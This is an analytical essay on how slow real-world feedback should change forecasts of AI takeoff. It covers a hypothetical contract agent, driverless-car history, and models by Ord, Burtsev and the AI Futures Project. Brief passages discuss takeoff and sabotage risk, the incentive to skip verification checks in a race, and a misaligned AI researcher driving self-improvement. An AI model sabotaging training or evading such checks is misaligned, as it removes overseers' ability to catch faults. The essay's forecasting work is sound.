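In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare driverless cars with AlphaZero. Both improved through a loop in which a better system could practise in more realistic conditions, producing the data for a still better one. AlphaZero needed only a few hours, but driverless cars took more than two decades, counting the work before Google's project, because safety limited how much larger each round could be than the last.

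We can put rough numbers on this. If a developer multiplies the number of cases by *g* in each round, going from *N*₀ cases to *N* takes

log(*N*/*N*₀) / log *g*

rounds. To get from the early fleet's 1.3 million miles to 275 million, a developer who doubles the mileage each time needs eight rounds, and one who increases it tenfold needs three.

A cautious expansion would delay the contract agent more, because every step includes a 90-day wait. Suppose the company signs 100 contracts, waits for the results, and expands to 1,000, 10,000 and finally 30,000 only if each earlier group was sound. The final test then takes about 360 days instead of 90, even with unlimited copies of the agent.

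Narayanan and Kapoor think that accepting more risk to go faster has mostly failed. Their main example is Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors that expanded more aggressively than Waymo. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver threw a woman into the path of a Cruise car, which ran her over and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to federal regulators. California suspended its permit, and General Motors later wound the company down. The collapse began with one accident, but the concealment makes it harder to tell how much of the collapse was due to haste.

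### Three replies

One reply is that the early cars learned inefficiently. Google's project began in 2009, before most of the methods behind today's AI existed, and a system that learned more from each mile might have needed far fewer miles before the service could safely expand. Waymo's new simulator supports this, since it draws on knowledge from videos unrelated to the fleet.

In a debate with Narayanan on Bankless' *LIMITLESS* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, accepted that a superintelligence would still have to learn from real-world data, but said it would need less than humans do and would get through physical bottlenecks faster. He estimated that SpaceX makes progress about five times as fast as Boeing, and expected a similar gap between a company run by superintelligent AI and SpaceX. If the same factor applied to the 17 years since Google started work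 on driverless cars, they would have taken a little over three years, which is a large saving but still far longer than weeks. Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes is a reason for some caution about that saving, because its first correction failed even though it had modern methods and billions of simulated miles.

Regulation and cost also caused some of the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor give regulation a "small but helpful role", mostly through the threat that a company might lose its licence. The California order shows that regulators can also stop a service directly. Slotkin puts more weight on public distrust, arguing that people punish visible mistakes by machines but tolerate about 115 deaths a day in crashes with human drivers. A fleet of thousands of cars is also expensive, and in the early years each test car needed a trained operator. Thousands of copies of a software agent can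 run without cars or trained operators.

The remaining reply is that most office work tolerates more error than driving. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that booking travel or serving customers is much less dangerous, but they think mistakes are still expensive enough to make learning on the job difficult. In the debate, Narayanan mentioned that a Canadian court held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer.

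However, testing driverless cars requires far more evidence. At 25 miles per hour, 275 million miles take 11 million hours of driving. The contract agent can negotiate the 30,000 contracts for its test in 5,000 hours, less than a two-thousandth of that. The driverless-car timetable is therefore much too long an estimate of the time needed to collect cases in office work. But it also leaves out the 90-day wait, which driving doesn't have.

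### How much of the delay was waiting

Waiting for individual results can explain only a small part of the 17 years. Waymo has not published how many learning rounds it went through, but even 100 rounds in a row, each with a one-week wait for results, would add up to less than two years of waiting.

The time needed to collect miles doesn't fully explain the delay either. Waymo's fleet now drives the 3.9 million miles needed for the simplest injury test in about a week. The early fleet was much smaller, but it also drove less than it could have. If its 55 cars had each driven as much as a Waymo does now, they would have covered the project's 1.3 million miles in about six months. The comparison is a little unfair, because Google built up the fleet gradually and had to pay operators. Still, it suggests that for much of that period the engineers needed better software more than additional miles.

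The remaining time went to making the cars good enough to expand and then to expanding cautiously. We can't tell from the mileage record how much went to each, because poor learning and caution would both keep the fleet small for many years. A much better AI could have avoided most of the delay if the main cause was poor learning, but if it was caution, the AI would still have needed evidence from the road to convince people that it was safe.

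Slow results would have made either problem worse. If every crash had taken 90 days to discover, the same 100 rounds would have taken almost 25 years.

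## How to put the feedback delay into a model of takeoff

That 25-year figure is based on each round having to wait for the results of the last. Before adding a feedback delay to a takeoff model in the same way, a forecaster should check whether AI research would also have to wait for results between rounds.

The loop in which AI improves AI includes running experiments, training a new model and evaluating it. If any of these steps takes longer, AI research slows down. The contract agent's 90-day wait for feedback is normally outside this loop, because researchers can design a better training method without knowing whether a supplier delivered. Such a delay slows the agent's progress towards reliability, but AI research continues.

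### What AI research has to wait for

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a mathematical model. An AI's capabilities are "narrow" if they help to improve algorithms and "broad" if they are useful in the wider economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into research, so the condition for AI research to keep accelerating without growth in computing power or human staff doesn't include broad capabilities. In principle, the contract agent could keep failing once in 1,000 contracts throughout a takeoff without slowing it down.

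They admit that this clean division is a strong simplification. An acceleration in narrow capabilities would probably also reach mathematics and much of coding, where answers are easy to check, and might later spread to work that is harder to check. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, make a similar distinction in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They note that AI agents can quickly test whether a change to AI software speeds up their own progress, whereas advances in biology might have to rely on slower and costlier feedback from the real world.

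An outside delay can still slow the loop, because some research needs the delayed results. For example, a developer may want to know which of two learning methods works better with 90-day feedback. If old records don't show this, the project has to wait for new results. Other projects can go ahead, so the effect on AI research as a whole depends on how many have to wait.

Feedback delay can also slow takeoff by delaying revenue. In a fuller version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues let AI's economic output pay for more chips and produce more data, both of which improve the next AI. If customers won't let an agent sign contracts until it has passed a 120-day test, the revenue and the chips it would buy arrive 120 days later. This matters for a takeoff that depends on growing investment, but much less for a software intelligence explosion, in which hardware hardly grows. As Forethought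 points out, software progress means getting the same capabilities from less computing power and data, so the core loop of such an explosion doesn't need a growing supply of data either.

People can also add a delay to the loop on purpose. A company might bar a new model from writing training code until the model has worked for two months without any sign of sabotage. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring outside evaluators to examine models before companies use them internally, and limiting how much capabilities may rise within a given period. Either rule could set a minimum time for each generation, however fast the AI worked.

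If work on the next generation of AI can start before the real-world feedback arrives, the delay belongs in the forecast of reliability, not in the forecast of research speed.

### How long one trip around the loop takes

Known delays in the loop range from seconds to decades. The times below come mainly from Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord of Oxford University.

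| Way of improving AI | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Redesigning the software around a fixed model | Seconds or longer |
| Fine-tuning and other training after the main run | Days to months |
| Training a leading model from scratch | About three months |
| Bringing new chip technology into factories and producing a stock of chips | Many months |
| Building a new chip factory | Years |
| Inventing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines | Decades |

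The fastest loops can't replace the slower ones for long. Ord expects that an agent which repeatedly redesigned its own supporting software would soon run out of improvements if the underlying model stayed the same. The main delay in a software intelligence explosion is therefore probably the training run. Chan and colleagues say that runs can now take three months or more, but that there is no direct evidence on how much such delays would slow progress. Developers might avoid these delays by improving one model many times after its main training run.

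Training runs have also been getting longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models had grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It estimates that a developer planning a run of more than about nine months would do better to wait and use better chips and algorithms. On its estimate, the trend would reach that limit around May 2027. But Eth and Davidson expect developers to choose much shorter runs during an explosion, when a model that took nine months to train would be out of date before it was finished.

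Public release dates are a poor guide to the length of the loop. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of a model's training and its announcement. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University, companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. The loop can therefore close before the public hears of the model.

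Most of the computing in AI research goes to experiments and other preparatory work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research spending on computing in 2024. For the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, the figures were about 12% and 23%. More chips let companies run more experiments at once, but each experiment contains calculations that must wait for earlier ones, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Only better technology, such as faster chips, makes a single experiment finish sooner.

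Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) roughly estimates how much training delays would slow such an explosion. In one version of its spreadsheet model, the explosion takes 5 months if every improvement takes effect at once, 10 months if the first training run lasts 30 days, and 16 months if the first run lasts 100 days. A separate calculation suggests that retraining would add only about 20% if developers had already been shortening their runs as research sped up. The results, which the note presents as tentative, suggest that a delay of about three months inside the self-improvement loop can triple the length of a fast takeoff, while the same delay outside the loop might add nothing.

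### Ord's model and the shortest possible generation

Many takeoff models treat AI progress as continuous, using equations in which capability grows faster the higher it already is. For some parameter values, capability reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord shows that this result depends on ignoring the generation time.

Let *A*(*n*) be the AI's capability after *n* trips around the loop, and let *T*(*n*) be the time the *n*th trip takes. Each trip adds an amount that depends on the present capability:

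*A*(*n* + 1) = *A*(*n*) + *f*(*A*(*n*)).

Capability stays finite after any finite number of trips, however steeply *f* rises, so it can reach infinity by a given date only if the AI completes infinitely many trips before then. This requires the generation times to shrink so fast that their sum, *T*(1) + *T*(2) + *T*(3) + …, is finite. Capability must also grow without limit over those trips, but the gain per trip can be tiny.

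Eth and Davidson's treatment of training time is an example of a sum that converges. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes three-quarters as long as the one before, all the runs together take no more than eight months, however many there are. If each run takes nine-tenths as long, the limit is 20 months.

Suppose that every new model also needs a two-week evaluation that nobody can shorten. In the eight-month example, ten generations would then take about 12 months and twenty would take about 17. Each further generation adds at least two weeks, so the total time no longer converges. Any such minimum, however short, rules out growth to infinity in finite time. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Growth would then accelerate while the generation time was falling, settle into a fast but steady exponential if each generation added a fixed percentage, and level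 off as the AI approached some other limit.

But a minimum generation time doesn't limit how much the AI gains in each generation. The table compares two rules that both start from a capability of 2 and have a generation time of 90 days.

| Day | Capability doubles each time | Each generation adds the square of present capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 90 | 4 | 6 |
| 180 | 8 | 42 |
| 270 | 16 | 1,806 |
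| 360 | 32 | 3,263,442 |

Both columns have the same delay, but after four rounds one is at 32 and the other at about 3.3 million. A forecaster who knows only that each generation takes at least 90 days can therefore predict very little about the first year. Few people who use these models expect infinite capability anyway. Ord adds that AI research would be dangerously fast even at ten times its present speed, with no further acceleration.

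The numbers in the table also depend on what *A* measures, which Ord regards as an unsolved problem. One measure Ord considers is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. For the contract agent, the equivalent is the average number of contracts between serious mistakes, which is now 1,000. If that number rose to infinity, the share of sound contracts would rise only from 99.9% to 100%. A forecast of "exponential growth in reliability" therefore means little until the forecaster names the scale.

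Ord's equations leave out chips, researchers and data, and take the gain and duration of each generation as given. They show what follows from a minimum generation time, but not how long that minimum is. Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period can't establish whether growth will explode, because that depends on later gains and generation times.

### Burtsev's limit on how fast a gain can grow

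Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks what happens to a small improvement as it goes around the loop. The answer depends on a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for the average number of people each patient infects:

*R* = χ*a*/σ.

Here *a* is how strongly an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of this benefit that remains after evaluation, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly research gets harder as AI advances. Each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle if *R* is above 1, and to a smaller one if *R* is below 1.

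Suppose a laboratory finds a trick that puts its AI slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Let ξ(*t*) be the size of this lead, *v* the pace of research and τ the delay before a better AI makes research more productive. The lead changes at the rate

ξ′(*t*) = −*v*σξ(*t*) + *v*σ*R*ξ(*t* − τ).

The first term shrinks the lead, because a laboratory that is ahead faces harder problems. The second enlarges it, because the improvement from τ ago is now helping with the research. If the lead grows exponentially at rate λ, dividing by *v*σ gives

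1 + λ/(*v*σ) = *R*e^(−λτ).

More research effort raises *v*, which shrinks the term λ/(*v*σ). Even if that term were zero, λ would be only ln(*R*)/τ. The lead can therefore multiply by at most *R* in each delay period, however many researchers or chips the laboratory adds.

The table shows how many times larger the lead becomes in a year when *R* is 2.

| Pace of research (*v*σ, per year) | Delay of 90 days | Delay of 30 days |
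|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 66 |
| 100 | 15 | 1,900 |
| Unlimited | 17 | 4,600 |

Shortening the delay from 90 days to 30 makes little difference when research is slow, because the laboratory spends most of its time looking for improvements. But when research is very fast, the same change turns a 17-fold increase into a 4,600-fold one. An inside delay that hardly affects AI research today could therefore become its main limit once automated researchers do most of the work.

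The limit applies only to a small lead over the expected path, not to capability itself. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, AI goes from broad competence to substantially greater performance in 0.45 years, which is less than the half-year delay. Without the feedback loop, this would take 72 years. The transition can be this fast because the AI doing the research already benefits from earlier improvements. A forecaster therefore can't divide the length of a takeoff by the delay and conclude that only a few doublings are possible.

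Nobody has measured *a*, χ or σ, so the scenarios use assumed values. Burtsev chose the half-year delay as a plausible figure. *R* may still be below 1. Using a closely related condition, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Since coding agents arrived, each point has made research about 9% more productive, though this gain seems to be rising. While *R* is below 1, a shorter delay makes each improvement fade sooner instead of making it grow.

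Burtsev's formula also shows why a developer in a race has a strong incentive to skip slow checks. Suppose *R* is 2 and the delay is 90 days, including 60 days spent checking whether each improvement works in practice. Without the check, the delay falls to 30 days, but some of the supposed improvements are worthless, which lowers χ. At the unlimited pace, the lead still grows faster without the check unless more than 37% of the benefit is lost. A 37% loss lowers *R* to 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, so three 30-day cycles achieve the same as one 90-day cycle. The calculation leaves out any harm that undetected faults do to customers, or to later models that inherit them.

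### Amdahl's law and the share of time spent waiting

A simpler calculation is often enough to see whether a delay matters. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl described how much faster a program can run if extra processors speed up only part of it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same reasoning to work that people share with AI agents. If waiting takes up a share *w* of the original time, and everything else becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

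1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

times faster.

Suppose a research project takes 450 days, 90 of which (20%) are spent waiting for feedback. If AI does the rest 100 times faster, the other 360 days shrink to 3.6 and the project takes 93.6 days, which is about 4.8 times faster. Infinitely fast AI would make it only 5 times faster.

| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up if the rest runs 100 times faster | Highest possible speed-up |
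|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 times | 100 times |
| 5% | 17 times | 20 times |
| 20% | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2 times |

The share has to be a share of calendar time, so Denain and Wu's figure of 10% to 23% for final training runs would be the wrong one to use. Their figure is a share of spending, and a company can spend heavily on experiments while a training run is under way. The law also assumes that the company has nothing useful to do while it waits. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, which says that people use extra processors to do more work in the same time. An AI company could likewise start dozens of projects while it waits for the first. It would then complete more projects each year, but a series of projects in which each needs the result of the last would take just as long.

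Economists have found similar ceilings for inputs other than time. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a model in which computing power stays fixed and the supply of automated researchers is unlimited. Under one assumption about how well researchers can substitute for computing power, software progress becomes at most about 30 times faster than today. Amdahl's formula gives the same ceiling if about 3% of the time cannot be shortened.

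Tasks that AI can't yet do also limit progress, but that limit can change. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between making AI cheaper to run on the research tasks it already does and enabling it to do more of them. If AI only gets cheaper, progress eventually stalls on the tasks it still can't do, and greater capability reduces the number of those tasks. Waiting for a delivery isn't a task, so greater capability can remove the wait only by making the real-world result unnecessary, for instance with a good simulator.

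Amdahl's law gives the effect of a single speed-up on a fixed list of steps. It has no feedback loop, so it can't show whether progress accelerates. It works best as a quick test of a claim such as "AI will do this research 100 times faster", which can be true only if waiting takes up less than 1% of the research time today.

### Which assumption matters most for the contract agent

At 1,000 contracts a day, the company needs 630 days for two learning rounds and the final test, and it spends 270 of those days, or 43%, waiting. By Amdahl's law, running more copies can make the process at most about 2.3 times faster.

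The next table starts from the faster schedule, with 100,000 contracts a day, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Total with final test |
|---|---|
| None (each round cuts failures tenfold) | 270 days |
| Each round only halves failures | 720 days |
| One round cuts failures a hundredfold | 180 days |
| 1,000 contracts a day instead of 100,000 | 630 days |
| A simulator reproduces nine in ten failures | 180 days |
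| A warning on day 10 catches nine in ten failures | 190 days |
| Engineers need 1 mistake per round instead of 30 | 270 days |
| The agent thinks 1,000 times faster | 270 days |
| Results arrive after 30 days instead of 90 | About 90 days |

The total time is roughly the number of waits multiplied by the length of each, so the feedback delay has a large effect. But the company can calculate the delay from its delivery dates. The largest source of uncertainty in the forecast is how much each round improves the agent, which nobody has measured for an automated engineer working with slow results. Different assumptions about this improvement give totals from 180 to 720 days. If each round cut failures fivefold, for example, the company would need three rounds, which would take 360 days.

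The rounds would also get longer if the company aimed for higher reliability, because a more reliable agent makes fewer mistakes to study. At 100,000 contracts a day, successive rounds would take about 90, 93, 120 and 390 days as the failure rate fell from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. In Ord's terms, the generation time is growing, while explosive growth requires it to shrink. An agent that learns only from its own real failures will therefore improve more and more slowly, even if the AI research behind it is accelerating.

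These calculations assume that failures are independent, that every result has the same delay, and that corrections add no new faults. The real total could easily be longer, though it could be shorter if a new model came without most of the faults.

Combining the agent with a takeoff forecast is easier with separate timelines for AI research and the job. Suppose AI research produces a far more capable model in month 12, regardless of when the company starts its learning rounds. If the company has been running them all along, and the lessons carry over to the new model, only the final test remains, and the company has its answer in month 15. If it starts them only when the new model arrives, and the model is no more reliable at first than today's agent, the answer comes in month 21.

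The gap between the two calendars depends on the job. A programming tool whose faults show within an hour could complete two learning rounds and a final test on the day the new model arrived, provided it had enough users. For a job whose results take three years, the same three steps would take nine years.

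## How far published takeoff forecasts should change

A feedback delay changes a forecast only if the predicted event depends on slow results. Some forecasters predict when AI will take over AI research, and others when it will be able to do every office job. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people may have in mind when they talk about AI timelines, including the first system with a particular ability and the first impact on the physical world. Slow results could matter a great deal for a forecast of the first physical impact but hardly at all for a forecast of the first system with the ability.

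### AI 2027 and the model that replaced it

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, which was their most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would last about 18 months instead of 12, from late 2027 to mid-2029. This adjustment lengthens every stage in proportion, whereas a feedback delay would lengthen only the stages that need real-world results.

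The same group, the AI Futures Project, now uses a mathematical model that it updates every few months. In August 2026 it added a delay inside the self-improvement loop, the time needed to train a new AI model before software improvements take effect, which made takeoff somewhat slower. The forecasting model assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, so slow results from outside the laboratory affect the forecast only through the forecasters' personal adjustments. Eli Lifland guesses that modelling data properly would lengthen the forecast a bit. Brendan Halstead gives each simulated takeoff a 25% chance of having to last at least six months, to allow for unknown steps that must happen one after another. This adds half a month on average to a four-month takeoff and nothing to a 12-month one.

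In November the group moved its dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks and be able to automate all white-collar work. A longer wait for supply contracts would hardly change the first prediction, but it could change the second, because virtually all tasks must include many whose results come slowly.

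### The evidence behind the November revision

The largest reason for the revision was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying the company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

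METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it strongly supports faster AI research but gives much weaker support for faster progress at jobs like the contract agent's. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes this point about the step from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that beats experts in every field. METR did not study that step, which people with longer timelines usually expect to be slow, for instance because AI companies lack data from other fields.

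Tadepalli also questions how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Anthropic may have given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would be sensible if AI had made them more productive. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times faster. At OpenAI, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that the OpenAI figures imply researchers work only about 1.3 times faster, which would speed up overall progress by 10–12%. Tadepalli thinks the true effect is larger, but not by much. If so, automated research will arrive later than the AI Futures Project expects, for reasons unrelated to feedback delay.

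### Davidson's estimates

Eth and Davidson's forecast of dramatic progress within months is about AI software. In Lifland and colleagues' November comparison, a simple model by Davidson gives superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. Forethought's estimates of 5 to 16 months, depending on training time, don't include any time spent waiting for results from ordinary jobs.

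Davidson's older model, published by Open Philanthropy, predicted a slower takeoff. It gave a median of three years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Full automation would need about 10,000 times as much "effective compute", which combines computing power with algorithm quality. Slow real-world feedback could lengthen this forecast only if it slowed algorithmic progress or investment, or if some tasks needed experience that no amount of computing could replace.

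### Lambert's friction and Erdil's longer forecast

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is becoming central to AI research but expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential curve. One reason is that agents are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's prediction error, while the best researchers balance many at once, and lowering the error doesn't always make a model more useful. Another is that each extra agent adds less. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day, and similar models tend to propose similar solutions. Companies also have to decide who gets scarce computing power.

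Lambert's frictions reduce the gain from each improvement but don't set a maximum speed. Slow feedback could do the same by making some improvements worthless without anyone noticing at first. METR found that the pace of progress roughly doubled, which is evidence against linear progress so far, though the frictions could still grow as companies use more agents.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether better AI could keep making much faster progress with a fixed stock of chips and real data. Kokotajlo thinks AI's need for so much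 data will disappear fairly quickly once research accelerates, while Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify high confidence in the whole self-improvement loop.

The contract agent needs three waits of 90 days, two for learning and one for the final test. The table shows how many 90-day waits would fit into each forecast.

| Forecast | Period | 90-day waits that fit | Where waiting enters |
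|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, instant improvements | 5 months | 1 | Nowhere |
| Forethought, first training run of 100 days | 16 months | 5 | Training |
| AI 2027 | 12 months | 4 | The scenario's dates |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | From a superhuman AI researcher in February–September 2027 to the end of the year | 1 to 3 | Training, plus personal adjustments |
| Open Philanthropy | 3 years | 12 | Growth of effective compute |
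| Erdil | From now to 2040 | More than 50 | Personal judgement |

In the fastest forecasts, the takeoff period ends before the agent can finish learning and testing. Erdil's forecast leaves enough time for two learning rounds and a final test, even for a job whose results take three years to appear, so adding a feedback delay would change that forecast little.

### What progress in mathematics can tell us

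Patel's change of mind in November 2026 depends heavily on mathematics, where results can be checked almost instantly. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In his essay on AI development, he now puts AI a couple of years, and possibly a couple of months, from matching the best human AI researchers. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030 and thinks this could plausibly happen in 2027.

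In 2023, AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel quotes Toby Ord's objection that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI research needs these abilities less than mathematics does, because an AI company only needs a training recipe that works.

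This is a good argument for faster AI research, since a model's error on text it has never seen is easy to measure. Cindy Wu, a critic Patel answers in his later discussion, says that much of the work lies in defining measures that models can't game. Patel responds that a real advance in learning should show up on many measures at once. His reply is fairly convincing for general learning ability, because a trick that exploits one measure usually won't improve results on the others, but it is less so for a job where every available measure is a quick check.

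AI's success in mathematics is even weaker evidence about slow jobs. Mathematicians can let a model fail 99 times and keep the one proof that passes, because the checker rejects the rest. But when the contract agent makes a mistake, the company has already signed the contract. Success in mathematics is therefore evidence about the hardest problems AI can sometimes solve, but it reveals little about how rarely AI fails. Software has a similar gap between what AI can sometimes do and what it can do reliably. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, as of March 2026, AI had a 50% chance of completing some easily checked tasks that take people between a month and several years, but that the tasks it could complete 90% of the time were much shorter.

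Mathematics has slow feedback too. It can take a century to find out whether a new concept was a breakthrough, as discussed in an interview with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson on the Dwarkesh Podcast. AI has advanced fastest in the parts of mathematics that are easiest to check. We would expect this if quick feedback caused much of the progress, but inventing a new field may also be harder than proving a theorem.

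Fast progress in mathematics should therefore change forecasts of automated AI research a lot. It should change forecasts for jobs with slow feedback only to the extent that we expect, as Davidson does, that automated researchers will find learning methods that work for those jobs.

### A procedure for adjusting a forecast

1. Write down exactly what the forecast predicts and what it assumes. The AI Futures Project, for example, assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.
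2. Split it into three dates: when AI automates AI research, when it becomes reliable at quickly checked work, and when it becomes reliable at slowly checked work.
3. For AI research, add only the waits that hold up the next generation and that the forecast leaves out.
4. For quickly checked work, add the time for learning rounds and a final test. With enough cases, this is usually days or weeks.
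5. For slowly checked work, multiply the feedback delay by the number of learning rounds still needed plus one for the test, and add the time to collect cases. Leave out any rounds that can finish before the new model arrives.
6. If nobody knows what kind of result would teach the AI the job, give several numbers of rounds a probability instead of choosing one. This mostly lengthens the late end of the range.

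As an example, suppose a forecaster starts from the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, a 50% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives by the end of 2027. The forecaster's probabilities that it arrives by the end of each quarter are 5%, 15%, 30% and 50% for 2027, and 60%, 65%, 70% and 75% for 2028. All of these numbers except the 50% are invented.

The forecast date for automated research stays the same, because the model already includes training time. The forecast for work whose results arrive within a day hardly changes either, because two learning rounds and a test take about a week at 100,000 cases a day.

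For the contract agent, each 90-day wait is roughly one quarter. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the new model needs only the final test, a 30% chance that it needs one learning round first, and a 20% chance that it needs two. In the remaining 10% of cases, each round only halves the failure rate, and the whole process takes 720 days, or about eight quarters. The chance that the company has shown the agent to be reliable by the end of June 2028 is then

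0.4 × 60% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% + 0.1 × 0% = 45%.

The last column of the table widens the range by moving 20 percentage points from the fastest case to the slowest.

| By the end of | New model has arrived | Contract agent shown to be reliable | The same, with more weight on slow learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | 50% | 18% | 12% |
| June 2028 | 65% | 45% | 33% |
| December 2028 | 75% | 60% | 46% |

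The median date for the contract agent is about August 2028, eight months after the median for the new model. Putting more weight on slow learning moves it to about March 2029. For a job with three-year results, the chance by the end of 2030 is 20% under the first set of weights, because the test takes three years even if the model needs no further learning.

An eight-month adjustment is about as large as some of the forecasters' own revisions. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would keep over all its human software engineers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for one moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that by August his median was November 2027, while Lifland's was still January 2030. For a job with a 90-day delay, uncertainty about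 when the new model arrives can therefore matter more than the delay.

### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to count the same delay twice. The AI Futures Project's current model has included a three-month training delay since August, so forecasters shouldn't add it again. Forecasts that extend past trends are harder to correct, because those trends already include the time researchers spent waiting. If research speeds up but the wait stays the same length, the wait takes up a larger share of each project, and the forecaster should add only the delay beyond what the trend already includes.

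Forecasters should also distinguish slow adoption from slow learning. If a company has a reliable contract agent but takes two years to change its purchasing rules, the wait delays AI's effect on the economy without delaying the agent's ability. Slow adoption can also slow learning, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's example of driverless cars, which had to learn on real roads. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, governments deliberately delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The scenario is a recommendation, and a forecaster who expects a delay like this should add it as a separate assumption.

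The most dangerous error is to assume that an AI is safe because it hasn't been proven reliable. Suppose an AI succeeds in one of every ten attempts to break into a computer network. It is unreliable, but over 100 independent attempts it has a better than 99.99% chance of getting in at least once. Similarly, an AI that does excellent research could speed up the development of its successors even if it still signs bad contracts. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher (make it reliably pursue the goals they intend), and that using a misaligned one for self-improvement would be extremely dangerous. A slow final test for the contract agent does not give anyone more time to solve that problem.

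Forecasters can also rely too heavily on a plausible theory of why progress must be slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but also predicted slower progress than occurred. Only company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Most of these results concern abilities that researchers can measure quickly, so they are a reason not to delay the first two dates in the procedure without good evidence, but a weaker guide to the third.

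### Signs to watch

For AI research, the most useful sign is whether the acceleration METR found continues. If Anthropic's pace rose from twice its earlier rate to four times, slow results could hardly be holding its research back. Lambert's view would gain support if the pace levelled off while AI did more and more of the work. We may find out soon, because the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to more than 26% in August, according to Patel. Competition between companies is another sign. Tadepalli regards Google DeepMind's recent return to the lead as evidence against a decisive advantage for companies with better internal models.

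Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Forecasters will learn more if they write down now what result would change their minds. Erdil, for example, expects that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Success would show that AI can learn unfamiliar tasks, but because both tasks give quick results, it would be only indirect evidence about tasks whose results come slowly.

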